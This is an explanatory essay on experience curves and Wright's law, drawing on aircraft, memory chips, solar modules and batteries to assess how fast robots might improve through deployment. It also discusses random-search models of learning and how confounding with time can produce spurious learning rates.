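# Experience curves and Wright's law as a precedent for robots that learn from deployment

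## What is an experience curve, and what could it measure for robots?

An experience curve describes how the cost of making one unit of a product falls as its makers gain experience, usually measured as cumulative production, the total number of units ever made. The cost falls by a constant percentage each time that total doubles. Economists and engineers also call this relation Wright's law, after Theodore Wright, an aeronautical engineer who published it for aircraft in 1936. Forecasters now apply it to many industrial products. Solar panel prices, for example, fell by around 20% for every doubling of installed capacity, according to Our World in Data's *Solar panel prices have fallen*.

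Much of the optimism about embodied AI, meaning AI that acts in the physical world through a robot or a vehicle, rests on the idea that these machines will get better through use. An experience curve would measure how much they improve with use, but the result depends on what goes on each axis, and for robots there are several candidates.

### The formula and its conversions

Write x for cumulative production and C(x) for the cost of the x-th unit. The experience curve is then

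C(x) = C₁ · x^(−b)

where C₁ is the cost of the first unit and b, the experience exponent, sets how fast cost falls. Doubling x multiplies the cost by 2^(−b). The starting value of x cancels out, so going from 10 units to 20 has the same proportional effect as going from 10 million to 20 million.

The learning rate is the percentage fall in cost per doubling, 1 − 2^(−b). Machine-learning engineers use the same term for an unrelated setting of the training algorithm. Older sources tend to quote the progress ratio, 2^(−b), which is the share of the cost that remains after a doubling. An "80% curve" therefore has a learning rate of 20%, while a 90% curve has a learning rate of 10%, so its cost falls more slowly. *Profit from the Learning Curve* (Hirschmann, 1964), a Harvard Business Review article, describes an 80% curve in which the fourth aircraft took 80% as much direct labour as the second,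 the eighth 80% as much as the fourth, and the hundredth 80% as much as the fiftieth.

The exponent is b = −log₂(1 − learning rate), which gives 0.32 for a learning rate of 20%. Some sources include the minus sign in b, so the National Academies' *Modeling the Economics of Greenhouse Gas Mitigation* (2011) gives the same curve an exponent of −0.32. Small differences in b have a large effect over a long run, as the last two columns here show.

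| Learning rate | Progress ratio | Exponent b | Experience needed to halve the cost | Experience needed to cut it to a tenth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 90% | 0.15 | 96 times | 3.8 million times |
| 20% | 80% | 0.32 | 8.6 times | 1,280 times |
| 30% | 70% | 0.51 | 3.8 times | 88 times |
| 50% | 50% | 1 | 2 times | 10 times |

Taking logarithms of both sides of the formula gives log C = log C₁ − b · log x, a straight line with slope −b. On a logarithmic axis, equal distances stand for equal ratios, so every doubling of output moves the point the same distance to the right, and every 20% fall in cost moves it the same distance down. Analysts like this form because a straight line is easy to fit and extend.

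On ordinary axes, the same data drop steeply and then form a long, nearly flat tail, which people misread as the end of progress. Hirschmann described an oil refinery's maintenance department whose labour hours seemed to have levelled off by 1956, but the 1958 figure fell roughly on the earlier trend. Logarithmic axes can mislead in the other direction, because they give the most recent doubling, which contains half of everything ever made, the same width as the step from the first unit to the second.

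### A worked example

Suppose a machine costs 100,000 dollars to make at unit 1,000 and the learning rate is 20%. Unit 2,000 is one doubling away and costs 80,000 dollars. Unit 8,000 is three doublings away and costs 100,000 × 0.8³, or 51,200 dollars. Unit 1,024,000 is ten doublings away and costs 100,000 × 0.8¹⁰, or about 10,700 dollars.

The first 20% saving took 1,000 more machines, the second took 2,000, the third took 4,000, and the tenth took 512,000. Each equal percentage saving needs twice as much new experience as the one before. The dollar savings also shrink, from 20,000 dollars per machine for the first doubling to about 2,700 for the tenth. Building the machines from unit 1,000 to unit 1,024,000 would cost roughly 16 billion dollars, so there has to be demand for a great many machines at the higher prices before the price can fall.

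In an experience curve, time affects unit cost only through the rate of production. If a factory's output is constant, each doubling of its cumulative production takes twice as long as the one before. If its output grows by a steady percentage every year, cumulative production doubles at regular intervals and unit cost falls by a steady percentage per year, the same pattern as in a forecast based only on time.

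The number of units needed for each doubling also depends on how many have already been made. A firm that has made 1,000 units can double its cumulative output ten times by making about a million more, while a firm that has made 100 million would have to make about 100 billion. New products therefore appear to improve quickly even when their learning rate is ordinary. Miscounting the early units also leads to a wrong estimate of the slope. In *Can stimulating demand drive costs down*, Lafond, Greenwald and Farmer (2020) dealt with this by estimating how much experience American factories already had when their wartime production records began.

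### Where the idea came from

Thompson (2012) points out in *The Relationship between Unit Cost and Cumulative Quantity* that military planners were using the idea at least a decade before Wright published. Wright, who worked at the aircraft maker Curtiss-Wright, plotted cost against the sequence number of the airplane and deliberately avoided calling his result a learning curve. His claim covered only a given model made in a given plant.

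Wright's version also covered only the average cost of all the units made so far, whereas many later users apply the same formula to the cost of the latest unit. The two are easy to confuse but give different answers. In the example in GAO's *Cumulative Average Formulation*, part of a cost guide from the audit office of the US Congress, the first 10 units cost 100 dollars each on average and the slope is 90%, so the first 20 cost 90 dollars each on average. The first ten therefore cost 1,000 dollars in total and the second ten cost 800, so the second ten were 20% cheaper even though the average fell by only 10%.

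The economist Kenneth Arrow introduced the idea to growth theory in 1962 as "learning by doing". Earlier models had assumed that technology improves with time. Arrow called such trend projections "basically a confession of ignorance" and objected that they gave policymakers nothing to act on, whereas a government or firm can choose how much to produce. Geanakoplos writes in *Arrow's "Learning by Doing" and Complexity Economics* that Arrow also concluded, from the psychology of his day, that learning comes from solving new problems, not from repetition. People who cite the curve often omit this qualification. It implies that a robot that has already picked up the same box a million times may learn little from picking it up again.

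In 1964 Hirschmann listed "experience curve" among the many names already in use for the pattern. Two years later the Boston Consulting Group, a management consultancy, used the phrase for the way a product's overall cost falls. Its founder, Henderson, explained in *The Experience Curve—Reviewed (Part II)* that he wanted a term distinct from the older "learning curve", which covered only direct labour. The distinction matters because a learning rate for labour does not show how fast the price will fall. At the Boeing plant that built the B-17 bomber, labour hours per airframe fell by almost 90% between September 1941 and August 1944. By the figures in Mishina's *Learning by New Experiences*, the price the government paid fell by only about 40% from the first plane of the mass-produced version to the last, because materials made up most of the cost of an airplane. The planes also improved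 over that period.

### Cost, reliability and capability

Nothing in the mathematics restricts the vertical axis to money. A review of learning curves in energy by Toribio Ramirez (2025) allows for cost per unit "or any other chosen performance metric". When people say that robots will learn from deployment, they may have in mind any of these quantities:

- the cost of making a robot, in dollars per machine;
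- the failure rate on a given task, in failures per attempt, per hour or per mile;
- the range of tasks the robot can do, and of places in which it can do them.

Wright's law was formulated to describe production costs. A humanoid robot contains motors, gears, batteries and sensors, and a factory that makes a million of these robots would presumably learn to make them more cheaply, as factories have with other goods. Experience here means cumulative production, so a robot counts toward it even if it sits unused in a warehouse.

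A reliability curve needs a different horizontal axis from a cost curve. Faults appear as robots operate, so the natural measure of experience is robot-hours, the fleet's total hours of operation (or fleet miles, for vehicles). If the curve had the same form, the failure rate after H robot-hours would be F(H) = F₁ · H^(−b). This is a hypothesis, and its implications depend heavily on b, because users often need reliability to improve by much larger factors than they would demand of cost.

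In an invented example, a fleet has logged 10,000 robot-hours and drops one item in every 100, but the customer will accept only one in 10,000. At a learning rate of 20%, that hundredfold improvement takes about 1.6 million times the experience, or 16 billion robot-hours. A million robots running day and night would need nearly two years to log that. At a learning rate of 50%, the same improvement takes only 100 times the experience, which a hundred robots could log in a little over a year. A 20% learning rate would be a great success for the price of the hardware, but at that rate of improvement in reliability the robot could remain unusable for a decade.

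Capability is harder still to plot because it has no natural unit. One could count the tasks that a robot completes with, say, 99% success, but the count depends on how finely the tasks are divided, because "clear the table" could be one task or thirty. Capability also makes reliability harder to measure. A company's average failure rate may rise when it sends its robots into messier kitchens, even if they are getting better at every task, and can fall when it withdraws them to the easiest kitchens, even if they are getting worse. A failure rate therefore means little unless the operating domain (the places, conditions and tasks in which the system is allowed to work) stays fixed or someone reports the change.

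Almost all of the historical data measure cost or labour, which is closely related to cost. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress* (Lafond, Bailey and colleagues, 2017) uses a proxy for cost for each of 51 products and technologies. The wartime study by Lafond, Greenwald and Farmer uses 152 monthly series of labour productivity for ships, aircraft and vehicles, together with unit costs for more than 500 military products. Psychologists, however, have long measured how the time a person takes to do a task, such as rolling cigars, falls with practice, and a few researchers have tracked defect rates in factories. Hirschmann reported that the time needed to replace a group of parts at a General Electric plant fell along a 76% curve, which is a learning rate of 24%.

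The hope is mostly that robots will become more reliable and capable. Wright studied how cost changed for a product that stayed the same, whereas new software can change what a robot can do without changing its hardware or cost. Cheaper hardware is welcome, but a cheap robot that needs a person's help every few minutes saves little work.

### The deployment loop

The argument is that deployment will bring these improvements through a loop. Robots at work record what their cameras saw, how their joints moved and whether each attempt succeeded. When a robot gets stuck, a person may take over by remote control, which leaves a record of the right way to do the task. Engineers select the useful data, train the robots' shared model on it, test the new model and send it to the whole fleet. The robots then fail less often or can do more, so existing customers use them for longer and new customers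 buy them. This puts more robots to work, which produces more data for the next round of training.

Business strategists have made a similar argument about cost since the 1960s. The firm with the largest market share accumulates experience fastest, so its costs fall fastest, and it can use its lower costs to keep its lead, which BCG describes as a self-perpetuating cost advantage. Those gains come from better tools, methods and skills in the factory, whereas robots that learn from deployment have to gain by collecting data and training a model on it. That process can fail independently at several points. The data may repeat what the model has already learned, training may turn good data into only a small gain, and customers may not care about a small gain or may care more about the price.

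The speed of the loop depends in particular on b, the exponent for the failure rate, and e, which measures how customers respond to fewer failures. Each 1% fall in failures leads customers to run the robots for e% more hours per month. If we ignore everything else, the fleet's monthly hours are proportional to H^(b·e), where H is its total hours so far. When b·e equals 1, experience grows exponentially and the failure rate falls by a fixed percentage every year. Above 1, the loop accelerates until something outside it, such as the size of the market, stops it. Below 1, the failure rate still falls, but by a smaller percentage each year.

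With a learning rate of 20%, b is 0.32, so e would have to be about 3.1 to reach the exponential case. If usage grows in proportion to reliability (e = 1), the failure rate falls by about 28% each time the age of the programme doubles, compared with 20% for a fleet that never grows. At that learning rate, the feedback helps only modestly unless customers respond very strongly to reliability. The model is crude, and it leaves out other ways companies can increase usage. Cheaper hardware also brings in customers, and investors can pay for robots that aren't yet good enough for customers to buy. There may also be thresholds, where a robot is useless at one failure an hour but worth having at one a day. In that case e would be very large for a while and close to zero before and after.

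## How fast did costs fall in aircraft, semiconductors, solar panels and batteries?

The exponent b largely determines how much a deployment loop can deliver. Most historical evidence about b comes from factories, and economists have studied aircraft and memory chips in the most detail, down to individual plants and firms. Labour hours, cost and price fell at very different rates in these industries, even for the same product.

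### Aircraft

In 1922, fourteen years before he published, Wright began studying how cost varied with quantity, according to Colasuonno's 1967 US Air Force thesis, *An Analysis of Progress Curve Conceptual Advances and Progress Curve Uses*. By Mishina's account, one of his two cases ran to fewer than 150 airplanes and the other to fewer than 40, so they covered at most about seven and five doublings respectively. He found that labour, material and overhead costs all fell with quantity, assuming no major design changes. On logarithmic axes, the slope of his total cost curve changed at the 100th, 1,000th and 10,000th airplane, and the last two of these lay far beyond his data.

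A product's total cost can curve on logarithmic axes even when the cost of each component follows a straight line. Asher (1956) argued in *Cost-Quantity Relationships in the Airframe Industry* that the total is straight only if all the components have the same slope. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a machine costs 100 dollars, of which 60 are labour that gets 28% cheaper with each doubling of cumulative output and 40 are materials that get 5% cheaper. The first doubling cuts the total by 19%. By the tenth, labour costs about 2 dollars and materials 24, and the doubling saves only 7.5%. Over many doublings, the total's rate of decline approaches that of the slowest component, so a forecaster who extends the early slope will be too optimistic.

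Airframe planners nevertheless settled on a single rule of thumb. RAND, a research organisation that advised the US Air Force, calls it both the "Minus One-third Curve" and the "Eighty Per Cent Curve" in *An Airframe Production Function*. The two names describe nearly the same curve, since an exponent of minus one third leaves 79% of the cost after each doubling of cumulative output.

The Second World War supplied far longer production runs. In 1948, RAND analysts estimating the cost of alternative weapon systems were relating cost only to the rate of output. Wartime airframe data showed that cost also depended on the quantity already built, as Alchian (1963) recalls in *Reliability of Progress Curves in Airframe Production*. He finished the study in 1949, fourteen years before it appeared in a journal. It covered 22 airframe factories, and he found no sign that unit costs had stopped falling,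 though he could not tell whether the decline would continue at much larger outputs.

He also tested the curves' predictions. Colasuonno reports that an industry-wide curve, or one for a general type such as bombers, was off by 25% on average over the first 1,000 aircraft. A curve fitted to the manufacturer's own past performance was off by 22%, so detailed knowledge of one firm's history improved accuracy very little.

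One of the factories Alchian studied was the Boeing plant in Seattle that built the B-17. The bomber was hard to build because some parts had to be accurate to within 0.005 inches and each plane held over six miles of wire. Labour per airframe fell almost 90%, from an average of 142,837 hours in September 1941 (about 71 years of one person's work) to 15,316 hours in August 1944 (less than eight years). Mishina fitted a curve to the 40 months of data and got a learning rate of 27.9% over roughly ten doublings of output.

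The price of the mass-produced B-17 fell about 40%, from 242,200 dollars for the first plane to 144,824 for the last, which implies a much lower learning rate. Boeing built 6,847 of this version, or nearly 13 doublings, so the price fell by only about 4% per doubling. If the 134 B-17s that Boeing had built earlier also count as experience, the same price fall took fewer than six doublings, and the rate rises to about 9%. Neither figure is adjusted for inflation.

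Part of the gap between the labour rate and the price rate arises because a firm can cut labour hours by spending more on something else. G. W. Carr, an early critic of the straight-line curve whom Colasuonno discusses, described two competing manufacturers with almost identical overall costs. One paid for many hours of expensive labour and spent little on tools, while the other spent heavily on tools and used about 20% less labour. A plant that switched from the first approach to the second would show substantial learning when measured in labour hours, but its planes would cost about as much to build as before.

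Wright's list of causes included workers becoming more proficient, fewer disruptive design changes, set-up time spread over more units, and tooling that let less skilled people do the job. Wartime plants made extensive use of such tooling, adopting assembly lines and precision tools from car making. Werner Hirsch, an economist who collected data by department in 1952, found average learning rates of about 13% for machining and 25% for assembly. Workers can only partly change the speed of a machine, but they can find many ways to fit parts together faster.

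The slope also depends on how well the factory was prepared. A Boeing study concluded that careful planning and tooling before production make the first unit cheaper and the curve flatter, since fewer mistakes remain to be fixed. A high learning rate can therefore be a sign of poor preparation. The gains can also be lost. Labour on the B-17 climbed back to 21,357 hours per plane in December 1944, as Boeing cut output and began converting the plant to a newer bomber, even though cumulative production was still rising.

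### Memory chips and transistors

For many years the standard estimate of the learning rate for semiconductors was 28%. Irwin and Klenow (1994), in *Learning-by-Doing Spillovers in the Semiconductor Industry*, traced it back through a government report to a 1974 magazine article and a Commerce Department study. The Commerce Department study compared average prices with total output for 1964 to 1975, using data from a bank's newsletter, and controlled for nothing else. It also seems to have left out Japanese and European production, which would understate experience and make learning look faster than it was.

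Irwin and Klenow had much better data. They used quarterly prices and shipments for 32 firms from 1974 to 1992, covering seven generations of DRAM, the standard type of computer memory chip, from the 4K chip (about 4,000 bits) to the 16M chip (about 16 million). Firms keep their production costs secret, so the two economists had to infer them. They assumed that each firm chooses its output in the light of what its rivals produce, which gives a simple relation between price, market share and cost:

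cost of one more chip = price × (1 − market share ÷ 1.8)

The 1.8 is their baseline for how strongly buyers respond to price, meaning that a 1% lower price sells 1.8% more chips. A firm with 18% of the market has a cost equal to 90% of the price, while a firm that has just launched a new chip and has the whole market has a cost of only 44% of the price. As rivals arrive, the price would fall towards cost even if nobody learned anything. Cost in this formula is the cost of making a chip minus the future savings that today's output will bring, so a firm may rationally sell early chips for less than they cost to make.

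With this correction, the learning rate ranged from 10% to 27% depending on the generation, with an average of 20%. The correction changed the average little, since simply comparing price with world output gave 16% to 24%. The estimates for single generations are less certain. When Irwin and Klenow also allowed for steady improvement over time, the average was still 18%, but the rate for the 1M chip dropped from about 18% to 1%, and the rate for the 4M chip rose from 19% to nearly 32%. Output and time had moved together too closely for the data to separate them well. Other economists, using shorter series and other methods, had found 7% for the 4K chip and 36% for the 1M chip. *Learning by Doing and Multiproduction Effects Over the Life Cycle*, a later study of the same industry, finds smaller learning effects once it allows for firms making several kinds of chip at once, and larger effects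 early in a chip's life.

The physical change was mostly in yield, the share of chips that work. Early in a chip's production, as many as 90% of the chips can be faulty, but with experience that figure can fall below 10%. Engineers learn from each production run which impurities and misalignments spoil the chips, and adjust the process. Yield factors accounted for roughly 80% of the cost of making a 64K chip in 1982, according to an OECD estimate that Irwin and Klenow cite. If the cost of processing a wafer (the silicon disc that holds many chips) stays the same, raising the yield from 10% to 90% cuts the cost of each working chip to a ninth. At a learning rate of 20%, a fall that large takes about ten doublings of cumulative output. After that, improving the yield can't lower costs much further, because yield cannot exceed 100%.

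Irwin and Klenow also estimated how much chipmakers learn from each other. They counted a firm's experience as all the chips it had made plus a fraction of those made by everyone else, and estimated that fraction at about 0.3. A firm that has made 10 million of the world's 100 million chips therefore has an effective experience of 10 + 0.3 × 90, or 37 million chips. The firm learns about three times as much from an extra chip of its own as from a rival's, but its rivals have made so many more chips that most of its effective experience comes from them. Firms learned as much from foreign rivals as from domestic ones, and Japanese firms learned no faster than others, though many Americans at the time believed they did.

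Experience with one generation of chip meaningfully lowered the cost of the next in only two of seven cases, 4K to 16K and 256K to 1M. Several firms entered the market for the 64K and 256K chips without having made the previous generation. This counts against expecting each robot model to benefit from experience with the last, although a firm can copy software to a new machine much more easily than it can copy the settings of a chip factory.

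If yield gains run out and experience does not carry over from one chip generation to the next, ordinary learning cannot explain why the cost of a transistor fell so far. Most of the explanation is that the industry measured cost per transistor, and each generation of chips held more transistors. Between the 4K and the 16M chip, the number of bits on a chip rose 4,096-fold, and this kind of memory uses about one transistor per bit. If makers sold the same number of chips in each generation at the same price per chip, each generation would quarter the cost per bit while roughly quadrupling the total number of bits ever made. The cost per bit would then halve with each doubling of total bits, a learning rate of 50%. If they sold four times as many chips each time, total bits would grow about sixteenfold per generation and the learning rate would be 29%. The same factories can therefore show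 different learning rates depending on whether the curve is drawn per chip or per transistor.

The number of doublings matters at least as much as the slope. If cost falls 20% with each doubling of cumulative output, forty doublings reduce it to about 1/7,500 of its starting level. Forty doublings from the first plane would take about a trillion planes, which no aircraft maker will ever build, but a few dozen large processors together contain more than a trillion transistors. Transistor output could double so many times because engineers kept making transistors smaller, which let factories produce vastly more of them without using vastly more silicon, and because buyers kept finding uses for them. Robots are large objects, like airplanes and cars, so their makers cannot multiply output by shrinking them in the same way.

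Trade policy also affected prices in this industry. After a 1986 trade agreement, the Japanese government pressed its chip makers to cut output. Irwin and Klenow estimate that this had about the same effect on the 64K and 256K chips as a 25% rise in Japanese producers' costs. Anyone fitting a curve to prices alone would have mistaken this for a setback in learning.

### Solar panels

The learning rate of around 20% for solar panels refers to the price per watt of the module, the finished panel without its mounting or installation. The watt is a unit of performance, as the bit is for memory, so the price per watt can fall even when a panel costs just as much to make. Manufacturers rate modules under standard sunlight of 1,000 watts per square metre, which gives

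cost per watt = cost per square metre ÷ (1,000 × efficiency)

where efficiency is the share of sunlight that the module turns into electricity. Suppose, for illustration, that the cost of a square metre falls by 40% while efficiency rises from 15% to 20%. The cost per watt is then 0.6 × 0.75, or 45%, of what it was. Because the two effects multiply, analysts compare their logarithms to divide up the credit, and here efficiency would get 36% of it.

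*Evaluating the Causes of Cost Reduction in Photovoltaic Modules* (Kavlak, McNerney and Trancik, 2018) gives a much fuller breakdown, separating module efficiency, materials, plant size and research. Manufacturers have cut thinner silicon wafers, wasted less silicon and built far larger factories. Research explains some of these changes, since it lowers costs by raising efficiency or saving material. This matters for robots that learn from deployment because, if much of the fall in cost came from laboratories, building more panels would have contributed to it only indirectly, by giving firms a reason to pay for research.

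The solar learning rate also depends on the start date. Lafond and colleagues note that earlier work found a lot of variation around the solar trend and attributed it to industry dynamics and international trade. In their own forecasting model, each year's unexpected price change carries over into all later years, so the price can move far from the original trend line and may not return to it. In the mid-2000s, for instance, a shortage of refined silicon kept module prices up for several years, and they fell steeply once suppliers had built new capacity.

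Suppose the underlying learning rate is 20%, but an analyst's series begins in a year when a shortage has pushed the price 30% above trend. If the price is back on trend by the end, a series covering four doublings will give a learning rate of 25%, and one covering ten will give 22%, because the same distortion is spread over more experience. If the series instead ends in a shortage, the estimate will be too low. Recent doublings matter most for a forecast, but because there are few of them, an estimate based on them is the most easily distorted by one odd year.

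### Lithium-ion batteries

Battery prices are usually quoted per kilowatt-hour of storage, and it matters whether the price is for a cell or a pack, because a pack contains many cells plus a casing, cooling and electronics, which have their own cost trends. Annual surveys report an average over many buyers, which can fall when customers switch to a cheaper chemistry, such as lithium iron phosphate, even if no single product gets cheaper. Raw material prices also affect the average. Average pack prices rose in 2022, when lithium was expensive, although factories were making more batteries than ever. As in the aircraft example, materials will account for a growing share of the cost as manufacturing gets cheaper, and experience in a battery factory does not lower the price of lithium.

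Besides making storage cheaper, manufacturers put more energy into each litre and kilogram of cell by improving the electrode materials and packing in more of the material that stores charge. Ziegler and Trancik (2021), in *Re-examining Rates of Lithium-Ion Battery Technology Improvement and Cost Decline*, re-estimated the learning rate with energy density counted as part of what the buyer gets. If the price per kilowatt-hour falls by 20% per doubling and energy density rises by 6% (both figures invented), then the price per unit of density-adjusted storage falls by 1 − 0.8 ÷ 1.06, or about 25%.

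The right figure depends on the buyer. Someone installing a battery beside a power station hardly cares how much space it takes up, so the price per kilowatt-hour is nearly all that matters to them. A walking robot has to carry its battery, and every extra kilogram needs stronger motors, which drain the battery faster. A robot designer would therefore pay more per kilowatt-hour for a lighter pack, and for them the price series understates how much batteries have improved.

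### The four records together

| Industry | What fell | Period and measure of experience | Learning rate | Doublings covered | What changed physically |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft: B-17, labour | Direct labour hours per airframe | 1941–44, planes built | 28% | About 10 | Tooling, worker skill, simpler jobs |
| Aircraft: B-17, price | Price paid by the government | 1941–45, planes built | 4%, or 9% if earlier models count | 13, or 6 if earlier models count | As above, but materials cost fell less |
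| Memory chips | Cost per chip, inferred from price | 1974–92, chips of each generation | 20% on average, range 10–27% | 12 in bits per chip, from 4K to 16M | Share of working chips; more bits on each |
| Solar modules | Price per watt | Installed capacity | Around 20%, sensitive to start date | No figure given | Efficiency, less silicon, larger plants |
| Lithium-ion batteries | Price per kilowatt-hour | Storage capacity produced | No figure given; higher if energy density counts | No figure given | Cell materials, energy density, larger plants |

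Three of the rows have rates at or above 20%, but one measures hours of work, another an estimate of cost, and another a market price. The B-17 also has two rates that differ by a factor of three or more.

Robot makers buy battery cells and chips from industries whose cumulative output is already enormous. They get low prices but add very little to that output, so demand from cars, phones and data centres will determine how fast those prices keep falling. Few gearboxes and motors designed especially for humanoid robots exist, so a few thousand robots can double the total, and the cost of these parts should fall quickly at first. Parts whose costs fall slowly will then make up more and more of a robot's total cost, so that total will fall more slowly over time, as Wright found for aircraft.

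A robot's skill differs from the units of performance in these records (bits, watts and kilowatt-hours), which buyers can measure quickly and where each extra unit is as good as the last. Chip yield is the closest parallel to what robot developers hope for, because failure rates fell by a large factor as manufacturers gained experience. But chip factories repeat one process under the cleanest conditions their engineers can arrange, and a robot in a home has no such control over its surroundings.

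## Why does cost fall with cumulative output, and is output the cause?

Engineers in the chip factories studied each production run to see what was spoiling the chips, so making more chips clearly helped them make cheaper ones. That doesn't explain why savings come in equal percentages per doubling in industries as different as aircraft and solar panels. A good fit to the curve also doesn't prove that output lowers cost, because the two can follow a perfect experience curve even if making more units has no effect on cost. The same problem applies to robots, since a company that puts more of them to work is usually also adopting better models and buying more computing power.

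### Improvement as random search

The economist John Muth offered an explanation in 1986 that needs only trial and error. A manufacturer tries one new production method after another. Each has a random cost, and the manufacturer adopts it only if it is cheaper than the best method so far. In the simplest version, every cost between 0 and 1 is equally likely, and the expected cost after t attempts is

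c(t) = 1 / (1 + t)

After 9 attempts, the best method found so far costs a tenth of the starting value on average, and after 99 it costs a hundredth. Once the number of attempts is large, doubling it roughly halves the cost, which is a learning rate of 50% if experience is measured in attempts.

In *The Role of Design Complexity in Technology Improvement*, McNerney, Farmer and colleagues (2009) explain that when the current cost is c, on a scale from 0 to 1, a random attempt has probability c of beating it, and a successful attempt cuts the cost in half on average. One attempt in ten succeeds at a cost of 0.1, but only one in twenty at 0.05. Each halving of cost therefore takes about twice as many attempts as the last, which is the pattern of an experience curve.

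Good methods may be rarer than this simple version assumes. The model allows for this by making the chance of finding a method cheaper than some small cost c proportional to c^γ, where a larger γ (gamma) means that good methods are rarer. The exponent of the curve is then 1/γ. If γ is 3, the chance of finding a method below half the current cost is one-eighth the chance of finding one below the current cost, and the learning rate drops from 50% to 21%.

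Muth treated the product as a single thing. McNerney and colleagues simplified a later model in which the product has several parts and changing one part also changes the cost of others. In their version, each part affects d parts, counting itself. An engineer picks a part at random, draws new costs for the d parts it affects, and keeps the change only if their total cost falls.

Suppose every part has already fallen to a cost of 0.1, and new costs between 0 and 1 are equally likely. A part that affects nothing else improves in 10% of attempts. A group of two needs new costs that add up to less than 0.2, which happens in 2% of attempts, and a group of three succeeds in about 0.45%. The exponent becomes

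b = 1 / (γ · d)

so more interdependence means slower improvement. With γ = 1, the learning rates are as follows.

| Parts affected by each change (d) | Exponent b | Learning rate per doubling of attempts |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 50% |
| 2 | 0.50 | 29% |
| 3 | 0.33 | 21% |
| 5 | 0.20 | 13% |
| 10 | 0.10 | 7% |

The 80% curve appears when γ times d is about 3. The total number of parts does not affect the exponent, so a machine with thousands of parts eventually improves at the same rate as one with ten if d is the same, although its cost takes longer to reach the straight line.

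In real designs, some parts affect many others and some affect few. Engineers can improve a part by changing it or by changing another part that affects it, and its long-run progress depends on whichever of these changes disturbs the fewest parts. If every such change disturbs many parts, the part becomes a bottleneck and, like the slowest component in the aircraft example, eventually sets the slope for the whole product. In one simulated design with seven parts, a single part was much harder to improve than the rest, and total cost stayed flat for long periods before dropping sharply. In another, four parts were equally hard to improve, and cost fell fairly smoothly.

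### What the search models would predict for robots

The parts of a robot depend heavily on each other. A new camera changes the images the vision software has to interpret, and a heavier gripper changes how the arm moves and so which control settings work. If every change disturbs five parts, the formula gives a learning rate of 13% per doubling of attempts when γ = 1, and a lower rate if good changes are rarer. Muth's model would treat each complete version of the robot as one draw, so the dependence between parts would affect improvement only through γ. Versions whose parts all work well together are hard to find by chance, so γ would probably be high and improvement slow in that model too.

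These models can describe failures as well as costs, because they apply to any quantity that adds up across parts, and the rates of rare failures nearly add up. A robot that misidentifies 1% of objects and drops 2% of them fails on about 3%. Under these models, a robot's failure rate might hardly change for a year and then fall abruptly if one component causes most of the failures.

Robots that run on a single neural network are harder to classify. Such a network has no separate vision and control modules to keep compatible, but retraining it can change its behaviour on every task at once, so it may get better at folding towels and worse at handling plates. If the company accepts a new version only when total failures fall, each retraining resembles a random draw for a very large group of components, which would imply slow progress. But training uses recorded errors to decide how to change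 the network, and McNerney and colleagues acknowledge that an intelligent designer should do better than their random one. Their formula is therefore probably too pessimistic here, though by how much is unclear.

Experience in both models means attempts at improvement. Output stands in for attempts only if firms try new things in proportion to how much they make, and McNerney and colleagues list investment, research spending and even time as possible substitutes. A fleet whose software nobody changes makes no attempts at all, however many hours it runs. (A power law can also arise from the way rare faults come to light during use, which is a separate argument covered later.)

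McNerney and colleagues proposed testing their theory by comparing the exponents of different products with engineers' charts of which parts depend on which. But γ also affects the exponent and is hard to measure separately.

### How a curve can appear without any learning

The economist Devendra Sahal pointed out in 1979 that two steady trends are enough to produce an experience curve. Suppose cumulative output x grows at a constant rate r, so that it is proportional to e^(rt) after t years, while cost falls at a constant rate m, in proportion to e^(−mt). Solving the first expression for t and substituting it into the second gives

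C ∝ x^(−m/r)

This is Wright's law with b = m/r, but the derivation does not assume that output affects cost. Research in another country could be lowering the cost, and the log-log plot would still be a straight line.

This works well for solar modules. In the 41 years of data that Lafond and colleagues used to study forecasts, the logarithm of the price fell by 0.121 a year on average while the logarithm of cumulative output rose by 0.318. The ratio is 0.38, the same as the exponent they got by fitting the experience curve directly, and it implies a learning rate of 23%.

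The same data show what happens when the two trends have little to do with each other.

| Product | Fall in price or cost per year | Growth in cumulative output per year | Fitted exponent | Learning rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Solar modules | 11% | 37% | 0.38 | 23% |
| Isopropyl alcohol | 4% | 2% | 1.68 | 69% |
| Wind turbines | 4% | 43% | 0.07 | 5% |

Isopropyl alcohol and wind turbines got cheaper at nearly the same annual rate, but the alcohol appears to have a learning rate more than ten times as high, because its output was growing slowly. Perhaps its manufacturers learned an extraordinary amount from very little additional production. It seems more likely that their costs fell for reasons unrelated to how much they made. (For wind turbines, whose output grew erratically, the fitted exponent is somewhat below the simple ratio of 0.11.)

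Analysts could separate the effect of cumulative output from that of time if output fluctuated enough, but adding up production smooths out the fluctuations. In US Air Force contracts between January 1942 and January 1944, the monthly growth rate of production had a standard deviation of 0.047, compared with only 0.006 for cumulative production. Cumulative output and time therefore follow nearly identical trends, and in a statistical model that includes both, small changes in the data or method can shift most of the estimated effect from one to the other. This similarity also explains why forecasts based on time alone often do about as well as those based on output.

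### Other explanations for falling costs

The economist William Nordhaus (2011), in *The Perils of the Learning Model For Modeling Endogenous Technological Change*, worked out how large the error could be. He assumed that cost falls partly through learning from output, with a true exponent b, and partly at a steady rate h from everything else, including research, larger factories and inventions in other industries. Demand grows at a rate z for reasons unrelated to price, and a 1% fall in price raises sales by ε%. An analyst who attributes the whole fall in cost to cumulative output will measure an exponent of

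β = (h + b·z) / (z + ε·h)

Nordhaus used an example in which costs fall by 1% a year for reasons other than learning, demand grows by 4% a year and ε is 1. With no learning, output grows by 5% a year and the measured exponent is 0.01/0.05, or 0.2, which looks like a learning rate of 13%. If the true exponent is 0.25, a learning rate of 16%, the measured exponent is 0.4, a learning rate of 24%. The bias is upward whenever b times ε is below 1 and costs are falling for reasons other than learning, so with b at 0.25, only a very strong response to price would remove it.

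The formula also covers reverse causation, in which lower prices lead to more output. If demand has no growth of its own and nobody learns, costs that fall for outside reasons still raise sales. With ε equal to 1, cumulative output eventually doubles each time the cost halves, giving an apparent learning rate of 50%. Buyers' response to price can also lower the measured exponent. In Nordhaus's example with no learning, the exponent is 0.2 when buyers respond to price, but would be 0.25 if they ignored it, because their response speeds up output growth and spreads the same fall in cost over more doublings. In a simulation from Thompson's 2012 paper, cited in the wartime study by Lafond and colleagues, cost depended only on time and persistent shocks, but standard methods still found an effect of experience when lower prices raised demand.

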